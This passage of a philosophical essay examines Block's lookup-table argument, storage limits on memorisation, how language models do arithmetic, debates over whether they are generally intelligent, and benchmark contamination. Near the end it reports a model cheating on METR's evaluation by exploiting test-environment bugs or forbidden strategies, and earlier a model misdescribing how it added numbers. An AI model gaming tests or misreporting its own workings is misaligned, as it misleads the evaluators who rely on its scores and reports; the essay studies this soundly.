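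Storing a time for each character takes surprisingly little space. An hour contains 3.6 million milliseconds, so each time needs about 22 bits, and the times for a 500-character reply need about 11,000 bits, or less than 1.5 kilobytes. If the text takes one bit per character, as Shieber assumes, the times make the table 23 times as large without adding any entries. Each further character of conversation doubles the table, so storing the times to the millisecond enlarges it less than five more characters of conversation would.

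If the machine must also react to the judge's pauses, as a person does who types "Are you still there?", the table needs a separate branch for each length of pause. Distinguishing pauses of up to a minute to the nearest second multiplies the table's size by sixty at every turn, which takes as much storage as allowing about six more characters per turn.

Shieber's limit excludes the table with or without its stored times, so the judge doesn't need a stopwatch to rule it out. A stopwatch can help the judge choose between two compact procedures only if the machine isn't programmed to imitate the one it doesn't use. A program that uses the school method could calculate how many sweeps the other method would have needed and delay its answer to match. It could also reproduce the other method's errors.

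However, although a machine can delay its answer, it can't answer before its procedure has finished. A judge who knows how fast the hardware is can therefore rule out any method that would have taken longer than the machine did. She still can't tell which of the remaining methods it used, and she has to learn the hardware's speed from outside the conversation.

### French's questions about associations

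In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the cognitive scientist Robert French suggested that a judge could learn about a candidate's history by asking about associations that people don't know they have. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word slightly faster when they have just seen "bread" than when they have just seen an unrelated word. A judge could measure such effects in a group of people before the test and then see whether the candidates show them.

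French also proposed questions that don't require timing the answers. The judge might ask how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, or whether "Flugly" would suit a film star better than a teddy bear. Most English speakers have an opinion about this without being taught one. They base it on the sounds of other words and a lifetime of cereals, toys and films. French thought that only something that had experienced the world much as we have could reliably give human answers. He concluded that the Turing Test tests human intelligence, not intelligence in general.

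Turing did not claim that every intelligent thing would pass, so this is no objection to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites French when discussing whether the test is chauvinistic, and suggests that two intelligent beings with different languages could converse through a translator. But a translator would not help Block's Martians with French's questions. They could discuss philosophy through one and still not know why "Flugly" is a bad name for a film star.

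French's questions concern the origin of a mind more than its present algorithm. A candidate that is trying to imitate people but gives very different answers probably had a different history from theirs. Matching answers are weaker evidence, because the candidate may have picked up the associations without living a human life. A program trained on an enormous amount of human writing, for example, could learn associations with the names of cereals and film stars from the text alone. French's argument assumes that experience is the only practical source of these associations, and the questions themselves can't confirm that.

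### The unfolding argument about consciousness

A similar dispute concerns theories that say consciousness depends on a system's causal structure. According to integrated information theory, for example, a network whose signals travel only forwards has no consciousness, however it behaves. In *The unfolding argument* (2019), Adrien Doerig and colleagues object that no experiment could support such a claim.

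A small example shows what they mean by unfolding. A circuit with feedback can record whether it has received an even or odd number of 1s by feeding its last result back into itself. To do the same for three inputs without feedback, one can build three copies of the circuit in a row. The first copy handles the first input and passes its result to the second, which handles the second input, and so on. The row gives the same outputs as the original until it runs out of copies. Doerig and colleagues argue as follows:

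1. Scientists test theories of consciousness against what people report or otherwise do.
2. For any network with feedback, there is a network without feedback that produces the same outputs from the same inputs.
3. No experiment that relies only on inputs and outputs can distinguish the two.
4. Scientists can't use internal activity as an independent sign of consciousness, because the theories disagree about which internal activity matters.

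According to this argument, no experiment can check a theory's implication that only the network with feedback is conscious, and supporters who allow that the other network may be conscious too have given up the theory.

A limit on storage rules out Block's table but not the unfolded network. Unfolding adds one copy of the network for each time step, so the size grows in proportion to the length of the conversation, not exponentially. Unfolding a network with 10^14 synapses, at 100 bits each, for an hour, with a new copy every millisecond, takes 3.6 million copies and about 4 × 10^22 bits. A memorising machine with that much storage would run out of replies after about fifteen words, so the unfolded network easily satisfies Shieber's condition.

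In *Refuting the unfolding-argument on the irrelevance of causal structure to consciousness* (2021), the psychologist Marius Usher disputes the second step. He argues that the mathematical results show an equivalence only for fixed functions from input to output, not for how a network behaves over time or responds to damage. In the example with the 1s, a fault in the feedback circuit affects every later answer, whereas a similar fault in one of the three copies occurs only once.

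Usher is right that damage can reveal a difference in structure, and neuroscientists learn a great deal from injured brains. But a judge at a keyboard can't cut a connection, so this gives her no new way to tell the networks apart. His point about time is stronger, because an unfolded network eventually runs out of copies, but it doesn't help a judge whose test ends before then.

The fourth step of the argument matters most for intelligence. An engineer who opens a machine can find out whether it has feedback, or whether it adds by the school method. She then knows whether it meets a proposed condition on its processing, but she can't learn from her measurements whether that condition is the right one for intelligence. Block relied on his readers' judgement, not an experiment, to answer that question.

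## Whether language models are memorising machines

Apart from ELIZA, the machines in Jones and Bergen's games were large language models, and nobody wrote replies for them as Block's programmers did. A developer starts with a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a vast collection of text. Training gradually changes the parameters until the network is good at predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. The finished model converses by adding one token after another to the text so far. Since people have already written down much of what one might say in a conversation, a sceptic may suspect that the model is a memorising machine and that training filled in its table.

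### How much a model can store

Applying Shieber's calculation to a real model requires an estimate of how much the model can store. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated this by training small models on random data. They chose each token at random from a set of 2,048, so a sequence of 64 tokens carried 704 bits. Random sequences contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing information about those particular sequences.

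As the researchers added sequences, the amount a model retained rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters reached about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 whole sequences. Across models of different sizes, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter as a 32-bit number instead of a 16-bit one raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

Other measurements are lower. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) describes experiments in which Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies. The models stored 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit if it appeared 100 times. Morris and colleagues regard their own figure as a lower bound, because training may not find the best way to use the parameters. They measured it on models with at most 20 million parameters, and a model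 with a trillion is 50,000 times larger. The true figure for such a model could be different, but a parameter stored as a 16-bit number can't hold more than 16 bits.

The next table gives the critical test length for a trillion parameters, at Shieber's rates of one bit per character and five characters per word.

| Bits per parameter | Total storage in bits | Characters | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
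| 1 | 1 × 10^12 | 39.9 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 2 × 10^12 | 40.9 | 8.2 |
| 3.6 | 3.6 × 10^12 | 41.7 | 8.3 |
| 16 | 1.6 × 10^13 | 43.9 | 8.8 |

Whichever figure is right, a pure table of this size could cover only about as many words as the question "Do you take lemon or milk in your tea?" A thousand times as many parameters would extend that by only two words.

Like Shieber's own figures, these assume that the judge draws evenly from all the likely texts. The table would cover more turns if she made small talk, choosing among 1,000 remarks at each turn. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store 36 billion replies of a hundred characters each. Three turns need about a billion replies and four need a trillion, so the model could store the table for three turns but not four, even at 16 bits per parameter.

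The calculation also assumes that the model has no store of information other than its parameters. Many products built on language models can search the web, so a judge would have to switch web search off. If she does, and the model keeps making sense for a page of free questioning, she can conclude that it isn't a table of whole conversations.

Developers often don't disclose how many parameters a model has. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) proposes estimating the number by testing how many facts the model can recall. The method relies on facts that can't be deduced from other facts. For example, a million random ten-digit telephone numbers contain about 33 million bits. If each parameter stores 3.6 bits, a model would need at least nine million parameters to store all the telephone numbers, or about seventeen million at 2 bits each. The paper also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues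 that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters.

Shieber's judge infers from a limit on storage that the machine isn't memorising conversations. This examiner reasons in the opposite direction, from successful memorising to a minimum amount of storage. In both cases, we can infer something about the inside of a machine from its behaviour once we know how storage limits behaviour.

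### Recited text and general patterns

A model that can't store whole conversations might still reproduce passages from its training text. Researchers commonly test for this by giving a model the beginning of a passage and checking whether it continues it word for word. On one definition, which Morris and colleagues attribute to Carlini and colleagues, a model has memorised a string if it produces the second half when prompted with the first.

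Morris and colleagues object that producing a string doesn't prove that the model memorised it. A model can write "cat" a thousand times on request, or correctly answer a sum that wasn't in its training data. To separate memorisation from general knowledge, they trained models on 64-token passages from the web, after removing duplicates, and then prompted them with the first 32 tokens. Models trained on very small sets completed every passage. With larger training sets, the success rate fell but levelled off above zero, at almost exactly the rate for passages that the models had never seen. Morris and colleagues conclude that for a large enough training set without duplicates, general knowledge of how texts continue explains all the successful completions.

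Ordinary training data may contain many copies of a famous speech or a software licence, and Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that repetition makes a model store more. Large models may therefore still recite some texts, but the finding shows that a judge needs a comparison to tell when they do. If a model continues a long and unpredictable passage exactly, memorising is by far the best explanation. If the continuation is short or obvious, she has to know how well the model does on similar passages that were not in its training data, and she can't identify those passages from a conversation.

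A model can also retain information about a passage without being able to recite it. Morris and colleagues tried to identify which passages had been in a model's training set by measuring how well the model predicted them. In some cases they scored 0.97, where guessing would score 0.5, although the model completed none of the passages word for word. They used the probabilities the model assigned to each token, which a judge reading typed replies doesn't see.

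The same experiments bear on Dennett's reason for excluding the table, which was that a system without room for every possibility has to do something cleverer. When the training set grew larger than a model could hold, the model began to predict unseen text better. Morris and colleagues mention a theory that this happens because a model that can no longer store each passage separately has to share information between passages, and the shared information is a general pattern.

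Commercial models are trained on far more text than they could memorise. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could retain only one bit for every 520 tokens. This is good evidence that a shortage of storage pushes a network away from memorising and towards learning general patterns. But rules of spelling and habits of small talk are general patterns too, and a network that had learnt only those would not be intelligent.

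### How models add

Arithmetic is a useful case for studying what a model does when it doesn't look up a whole answer, because we know several methods that would work. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses the suggestion that a language model is a lookup table learnt from combinations of tokens in its training data. It points out that a multiplication table that ends at 12 × 12 doesn't include 13 × 12. But a model that answers correctly might still be using many small tables or rules of thumb rather than a general method.

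*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) is an interpretability study, meaning that it examines a model's internal computations directly. It looks at individual neurons, the small units that make up the network, and concludes that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Each important neuron responds to some feature of the numbers and raises the scores of answers that fit that feature. For example, one neuron, which the paper classes as responding to results between 4 and 6, raises the scores of answers written "5", "005" and "05" the most.

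Together, these neurons can pick out a sum, although none of them can add. Suppose the question is 47 + 35. If one neuron favours every answer from 76 to 86 and another favours every answer ending in 2, the answer with the most support is 82.

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported a similar division of labour in a model adding 36 and 59. One route through the network estimated the size of the answer, while another used the 6 and the 9 to compute its last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When Anthropic's researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

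The model described how people add fairly well, but its description was a poor match for what the researchers had found inside it. Its training text contains many explanations of the school method and none of its own circuits, so one would expect this answer from a system that learnt to explain arithmetic by reading about it. Pylyshyn noted that people also make up reasons after solving a problem. A judge therefore can't find out which procedure a system uses by asking it, even if the system isn't trying to deceive her.

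Correct answers don't reveal the procedure either, because all the methods give 95. Mistakes might reveal more. Someone who uses the school method and forgets to carry will say 85. A system that gets the last digit right but estimates the size badly may also say 85, but it may equally say 105, which forgetting to carry can't produce. If a model often made mistakes like 105, a judge would have some reason to suspect parallel routes. She couldn't use this method on a model that never got such sums wrong.

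Unlike a judge in a Turing Test, researchers with access to the network can switch off a neuron or change its activity and see whether the answer changes, just as damage to a brain can reveal how it works. The results are much stronger evidence of how the network reaches its answers than any number of correct sums.

But knowing the procedure doesn't settle whether to call it addition. Levesque's pamphlet also relied on a small table, and he cared about whether the procedure extends easily to longer lists and larger numbers. A bag of heuristics that works only for small numbers would not. A judge can check this by asking for larger sums, though a model may switch methods for these, for instance by writing out a long sum column by column in its reply.

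### Block's argument applied to language models

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner use Block's machine to introduce the debate about these models. They say that it doesn't process what the judge types "flexibly and efficiently". The storage calculation shows that a language model doesn't share the machine's inefficient use of resources, but it doesn't show whether the model is flexible, which depends on how it processes its inputs.

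One argument for treating modern systems differently from Block's machine is that they learn. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) argues that the objection applies directly to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because its makers built in human expertise and it searched a tree of moves. The paper finds the objection "much less plausible" for AlphaGo, which learnt to play the board game Go.

Deep Blue is a poor stand-in for the memorising machine, since it searched through positions rather than looking up finished games. A system that learns may still only memorise. Morris and colleagues trained models on random sequences by the same method that other models use to learn English, and the models could do nothing with the sequences except memorise them. We know from the training method that nobody composed the replies in advance, but Block thought his accidental table unintelligent even though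 nobody had composed its replies either.

Another proposal turns the difference in resources into a score. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) divides the logarithm of the number of cases a system can handle by the number of bits it stores. For a table with m entries of b bits each, the score is

log₂ m / (mb),

which shrinks as the table grows. The paper considers a version of Block's machine that covers every 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words. It has 10^400 entries and scores about 10^-400.

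Addition shows how the measure works. A table of all the sums of two two-digit numbers, with 8 bits for each answer, scores about 0.00017, and a table for twenty-digit numbers scores about 2 × 10^-40. The score of a 10,000-bit adding program instead rises with the difficulty of the task, from 0.0013 for two-digit numbers to 0.013 for twenty-digit numbers.

This formula neatly expresses the difference between a table and a general method. It depends on an internal fact about the system, the amount of storage, so it is a version of psychologism. It is less useful as a definition of intelligence. If a trillion-parameter model could handle every one of those 100-word conversations, it would score only about 8 × 10^-11, counting 16 bits per parameter. That is vastly higher than the table's score but far lower than the adding program's, and nobody would call the adding program more intelligent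 than the model.

Philosophers have also asked whose intelligence a model's output shows. In the comments on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), one reader says that the people whose work the software aggregates are intelligent and the software isn't. This is Block's "Jones thought of that", with the internet's writers in place of Jones. It would be a fair description of a model that only recited. But when a model writes a sentence that nobody has written before, no particular author thought of it, and human writers contributed the patterns that the model learnt from their work.

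Block allowed that a machine's intelligence can be its own even if engineers gave it its general methods, so learning from human writing doesn't disqualify a language model from having intelligence of its own. It matters whether the patterns it learned amount to general methods, so the objection that those patterns came from people depends on how the model processes its inputs.

A model's behaviour does sometimes show its origin. The philosopher Brian Leiter remarks in the same discussion that models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges, because they learn from written opinions and not from the unwritten reasons that often decide a case. French similarly proposed detecting a candidate's history by asking about associations that people pick up without noticing.

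Other readers there object that language models only interpolate, filling in gaps between examples they have seen. A contributor who has reviewed the research with Millière replies that the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation does not hold for language models. A text has so many features that almost any new input lies outside the range of the training examples in some respect, so virtually everything a model does with new inputs counts as extrapolation. He adds that models pick up new patterns from a single conversation, and that interpretability researchers have found circuits that are hard to explain as interpolation. He would rather ask whether experiments that intervene on a model's internal states justify attributing a particular algorithm to it.

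That is a better question, because one can test it. It also concedes that the test takes place inside the machine.

### Arguing from behaviour to general intelligence

Rapaport asks separately whether language models have passed a Turing Test, whether they passed in the right, "cognitive" way, and whether they are intelligent. He thinks whether we take a model to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence really is. Four researchers at the University of California San Diego have defended a bolder answer without first settling whether the models passed in the right way.

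In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models have general intelligence. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, which quotes the commentary at length, they informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. They point out that we judge whether other people understand by what they say and do and by the problems they can solve, without opening up their heads to check, and they propose judging machines the same way.

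Erika Johnson, in an article for the university, describes the three levels of evidence they use. The lowest is adequate conversation, the level of a Turing Test. The next includes winning gold medals in academic olympiads and solving doctorate-level problems in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. They judge that the best models meet the first two levels, and add that intelligence need not work the way it does in people.

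Block would agree with that last point, since he accepted that the Martians could be intelligent, but he would object to some of the others. Chen and colleagues answer the complaint that language models have no world model by saying that this requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed, but the memorising machine has a stored answer to every such question. They also say that people would consider "an entity that responds accurately to any question" profoundly intelligent, even if it never moved. Block's machine is such an entity, at least for an hour of questions, and most readers thought it had no intelligence.

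The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes this objection in the comments on Daily Nous. He says that a large enough lookup table could do any task that uses a keyboard, so the definition fails, and that the table's impossible size is "beside the point". He is right about the definition. But Chen and colleagues also say that no single test is decisive and that evidence accumulates, which is close to Moor's view. The table's size matters to a claim about evidence, because it shows that the models in question can't be tables.

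Maudlin goes further and says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give generally good replies without being larger than the visible universe. They prove this only if they are unintelligent, and the example of the table can't establish that. Anyone who uses language models as a new counterexample to behaviourism needs an independent reason to think the models lack intelligence.

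Eryk Salvaggio's *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026) traces the claim in *Nature* to functionalism. Functionalists usually hold that a state is a belief or a desire because of its causal role, including its relations to other internal states. A functionalist can therefore deny that the table has a mind, since nothing in it has to play those roles. Chen and colleagues' appeal to behaviour is closer to behaviourism, or to Moor's inference from good evidence, than to functionalism in this sense.

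Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that quite different processes can produce similar behaviour, a point they take from cognitive psychology. They cite pigeons that learnt to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they hadn't seen before. Their success doesn't show that pigeons reason abstractly about people.

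Quattrociocchi and colleagues' main evidence is a comparison of how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources. The models often classified a source the same way people did. When the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident ratings. The researchers conclude that matching outputs concealed a difference in how people and models judged.

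The study supports their view that matching verdicts are weak evidence of matching processes, but not their stronger claim that similar behaviour gives "no insight" into the processes, because the researchers found the difference by looking at more behaviour. A judge who asks only whether a newspaper is reliable will miss the difference, but one who also asks how sure the model is, and then changes the amount of evidence, can find it through a typed conversation.

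In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and language models as two black boxes. He argues that we don't fully know how human minds work, and have no explanation of human behaviour that leaves out intelligence. But we built language models and know that they work by optimising the prediction of tokens, which he considers enough to explain what they do. He says that establishing general intelligence in a machine would require evidence that its known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour. *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer version in Italian, adds that not knowing the details of human thought doesn't entitle us to say that we don't understand systems we built ourselves.

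This is Stalker's old objection to Moor, and it has the same fault. "It predicts the next token" describes the model's task, and *Representation in large language models* notes that such a description doesn't specify the algorithm. A lookup table, a set of heuristics and a program that carries digits could all predict that 95 comes after "36 + 59 =". Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, argue that people who dismiss the models as "just next-token predictors" need to give further justification. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, says of the models' abilities that "we do not understand why we were successful".

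Vannacci's requirement is also impossible for any machine to meet, because every machine, including any that thinks, has a mechanism that fully accounts for its behaviour.

Maudlin has a better argument for treating people and machines differently. We know that we produce sensible talk by thinking, and other people have brains like ours, so their talk is good evidence that they think. A machine has a different history, and engineers worked hard to make its replies resemble ours. He compares this with shopping for apples. A quick look is usually enough to tell whether an apple is real, but not if you know that many people have been making convincing imitations and that the shop may stock them.

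The comparison explains why the same conversation can justify a conclusion about a person but not about a machine, though it doesn't justify concluding that the machine is an imitation. A suspicious shopper can check the apple by cutting it open, because everyone agrees what should be inside. Researchers have begun to examine the inner workings of language models and have found neurons that favour answers ending in 2, but neither Block nor his critics have said precisely what researchers should find if a model is intelligent.

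## Memorised answers and cheating in AI capability tests

Most tests of AI systems are more like a school exam than a conversation with a judge. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks, usually marked automatically, and developers quote a new model's scores when they release it. Testers try to exclude answers that the model saw in training or got by tampering with the test, so they impose conditions on how it reached its score. They can justify these conditions without a theory of intelligence, because they want the score to predict how the model will do on other tasks, and answers it memorised or got by tampering are a poor guide to that.

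### Systems built to pass a test

Maudlin's shopper has to be careful because people have been making imitation apples. One critic of the Turing Test generalises this worry using Campbell's law, which says that the more people rely on a measure to make decisions, the more they distort what it is meant to measure. He imagines a school inspector who meets pupils who talk well about the French Revolution and prime numbers and can play Mozart. She then learns that the principal expected these questions and that the pupils have studied nothing else for three years. The critic would likewise think a program very likely intelligent if it was designed to track rats across a city and happened to pass a Turing Test, but he would conclude much less from a pass if the program was designed for the test.

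Passing a test is stronger evidence of capability when incapable machines rarely pass it. Suppose a capable machine passes 90 per cent of the time. If an incapable machine passes once in a thousand attempts, the capable machine is 900 times as likely to pass. If developers find tricks that let an incapable machine pass 45 per cent of the time, the capable machine is only twice as likely to pass.

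One reply to the critic is that Turing had already solved the problem. Unlike the inspector, who hardly varied her questions, Turing's judge may ask anything, so programmers can't know which questions to prepare for. Another reply is that the judge should link the questions. The judge asks whether her big toe or a jumbo jet is heavier, then whether a symphony or a sonnet is heavier, and then which of those two questions is better for exposing a computer. Programmers might store answers to a million questions like the first two, but they would need a trillion answers to cover every pair that the third could refer to.

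The critic recommends secret tests and tasks outside a system's speciality, such as asking a program that composes music to chat. Others object that this could demand more of a machine than of a person, since plenty of people can't compose music or do calculus either. The best answer is that only a pattern of failures that would be implausible in a person should count against a machine, not a single failure.

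These replies work well when the judge can make up her own questions. A benchmark is closer to the inspector's visit, because testers give every model the same questions to make the scores comparable, and the questions are often public.

### Questions seen in training

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model receives a description of a fault and the code as it stood before the repair, and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. The original repairs are also public, so a model may have seen them in training, which is a form of *contamination*.

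In February 2026 OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, stopped reporting scores on this benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models did not solve consistently. Experienced engineers found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these problems. Some tests rejected correct repairs for not using a particular name.

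Yet a newer model, GPT-5.2, had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one problem, the hidden tests required a new parameter, "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 mentioned this parameter in its *chain of thought*, the working notes a model writes before its answer, and recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

Here the right answer was suspicious, because a good programmer can work out how to repair a fault, but not what name somebody else gave to part of the repair. Similarly, if an exam paper contains a misprint and a pupil answers the question the examiner meant to ask, he has probably seen the original.

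OpenAI then looked for contamination more systematically:

1. It gave another model, GPT-5, the description, the original repair and the tests for each problem.
2. GPT-5 had 15 turns to get a second model to reveal what it remembered. It could change its approach after each reply, and could even supply the opening words of the next one.
3. A judge model rated how much new information about the problem each reply contained.
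4. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away in its questions.

OpenAI tested three models this way, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's model needed only a problem's identification number to give the changed line of code and its position in the file.

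This evidence is entirely behavioural. An examiner could collect it through a keyboard if she had the original repairs to compare with the replies. The evidence shows that the models had seen some of the problems, but not that they relied on memory whenever they solved one. A model that can recite a repair might also be able to work it out. A failure to recite a repair doesn't rule out memorisation either, since Morris and colleagues found that models can retain information about a passage that they can't complete.

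OpenAI did not say what proportion of the problems its probes had found to be affected. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) reports an experiment that gave models a problem's identification number and a few pieces of its description, but none of the code. Every model showed signs of having seen more than 65 per cent of the problems, and reproduced parts of the repair or the tests for more than 18 per cent. The smaller figure is stronger evidence of memorisation, because a model familiar with a project may be able to guess which file contains a fault without having seen the problem.

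Another method is to compare a model's successful answers with the original ones. *DDBench* (2026) describes 204 successful repairs of faults in distributed systems, which are programs that run across several computers. Of these, 44 had no line in common with the original repair, and 53 were similar enough that the researchers examined by hand how the model had arrived at them. They found no strong evidence of memorising but say that comparing repairs can't rule it out. A model could remember a repair and write it differently, and programmers working independently may fix a simple fault in the same way.

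OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later estimated that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks and stopped models from looking up solutions during the test. It acknowledges that these changes don't address solutions that a model memorised in training. A tester can't remove those solutions by disconnecting the model from the internet.

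### Changing the questions

If a tester can't find out what was in a model's training data, she can change a known question slightly. Suppose that in a well-known exercise, Ann has 12 apples and buys 3 bags of 5, and the model must work out how many she has now. The answer is 27. If the tester replaces Ann with Bob, the answer stays the same, and a model that fails was probably relying on the exact wording. If the tester changes 12 to 14, the answer becomes 29, but a model that recites the original answer will still output 27. If she adds to the original exercise that 2 of the apples are green, the answer is still 27, but a model that uses every number it is given may subtract the 2 and output 25.

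*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) applies two of these changes to problems that models had solved without writing out any reasoning. One changes a single number in the problem, and the other only rephrases the question.

Changing the numbers works for the same reason that Shieber's argument does. If each of the three numbers in the apple problem can be anything from 1 to 100, there are a million versions, so storing an answer to each version of every exercise soon becomes impractical. But a program could solve every version of the apple problem with one stored recipe, by multiplying the last two numbers and adding the first. To expose the recipe, the tester has to change the structure of the problem, for example by having Ann give the bags away.

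The best-known study of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 school mathematics questions from a public benchmark and made 50 new versions of each by changing the names and numbers. They tested 25 models, reported that accuracy fell on the new versions, and took this as a sign that the models could not really reason.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the same models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. A score on 100 questions depends a good deal on luck. A model with an 80 per cent chance of solving any question, old or new, will get at least 84 of the original 100 right about one time in five. When it does, its score on the 5,000 new versions will still be close to 80 per cent, so it will appear to do worse on them purely by chance.

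Długosz and colleagues also found that the new questions contained larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said the range did not increase significantly. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder even for someone who understands the problem. After a correction for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) similarly argues that changing the numbers tests memorising well but also changes the mathematical problem.

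To find the cause of the drop, Długosz and colleagues asked all eight models to answer in several other forms. One model's drop disappeared only when it was asked to write a short program, so that a computer did the arithmetic. This suggests that the model had trouble with calculation rather than reasoning. Another model recovered when it had to list the quantities before solving the problem. For two models, the researchers could find no explanation except learnt patterns.

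The reply refutes the sweeping conclusion of 2024, but it doesn't show that models never rely on recall. All 20 models were fairly small and are now old. Długosz and colleagues say they would need to look inside the models to confirm their diagnoses, so even a well-designed series of questions left them with only hypotheses about the cause.

*MemoReason* (2026), a newer experiment with a better control, gave nine models documents to read and replaced the real people, places and other details with invented ones. All nine models did significantly worse on questions where this changed the right answer, but only three did significantly worse where the answer stayed the same. If the invented details only made the documents harder to follow, we would expect scores to fall about equally on both kinds of question. The difference suggests that the models had been getting some answers from memory,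 even though the documents contained everything they needed.

A model may also be able both to recall an answer and to work it out. *Reveree* (2026) tests models on security puzzles in which they must work out what a compiled program does and find a hidden string. For one public collection of puzzles, models could recall some of the strings from the descriptions alone. But renaming the puzzles and rewording their descriptions lowered no model's success rate on that collection by more than five percentage points. This is some evidence that the models could solve puzzles whose answers they might also have been able to recall, though a reworded description may still be enough for a model to recall the answer.

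### Problems that nobody had solved

A tester can avoid stored answers more reliably by setting problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI released in September 2026. The benchmark consists of 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose conjectures whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet connection but can consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

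GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, Astra brought its total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks progress on the problems, reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of them by 29 October. Any model whose training data includes those solutions will have to be tested on only the other 51 problems.

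No complete solution to any of the conjectures was known in August 2026, so Astra can't have retrieved one from its training data. Block's programmers couldn't have stored one either, unless they had solved the problem themselves. The model also has no internet connection, so it can't relay the question to a mathematician. For these problems, a correct proof is therefore good evidence that the system under test produced it.

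But a system can find a proof by an unintelligent search. A program could generate every possible text in order of length and submit each one until the checker accepted it. With unlimited time, it would find a proof of any provable conjecture without understanding it. The budget rules this out in practice, because a program trying a billion texts a second would get through only about 2.6 × 10^14 in 72 hours. At Shieber's rate of one bit per character, that would cover only texts of fewer than 50 characters.

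A search can be much more efficient than this and still require little insight. For example, a program might try thousands of small variations on known proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famously difficult problem may be solvable with an overlooked, slight change to an existing method. They cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who describes a spectrum of contamination. At one end, a model reproduces a published solution. Towards the other, it recombines known results and techniques, which can amount to legitimate research.

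The proofs themselves give some idea of where Astra's solutions belong. One of them settles a conjecture from 1962 about networks, which says that any network with n nodes and more than (k − 2)n/2 lines contains every tree with k nodes. (A tree is a connected network without loops.) Bloom calls the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". It goes roughly as follows:

1. Put the nodes in any order and look for a later node that has a line to the first one. Count every combination of an ordering and such a node.
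2. If the network has m lines, there are exactly 2m(n − 1)! combinations.
3. If some tree with k nodes is missing from the network, there can be at most (k − 2)n! combinations.
4. In that case 2m(n − 1)! is no more than (k − 2)n!, so m is no more than (k − 2)n/2. A network with more lines must therefore contain every such tree.

This looks like the product of an idea rather than a long list of cases, although the proof doesn't show how Astra came up with it. Astra found a proof for another problem in all four of its attempts. On first inspection, Adamczewski and Bloom thought these four proofs contained three distinct arguments, which makes it less likely that Astra was repeating one half-remembered proof. They also say that experts will need time to decide how much in the solutions is new.

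A failure on this benchmark is weaker evidence than a success, because a model may find a correct argument but be unable to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the 18-page version could cite.

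### Three scores from the same attempts

Even if a model has never seen a task, it may score well without doing what the tester intended. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate the model's *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

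METR's estimate depended almost entirely on what it did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
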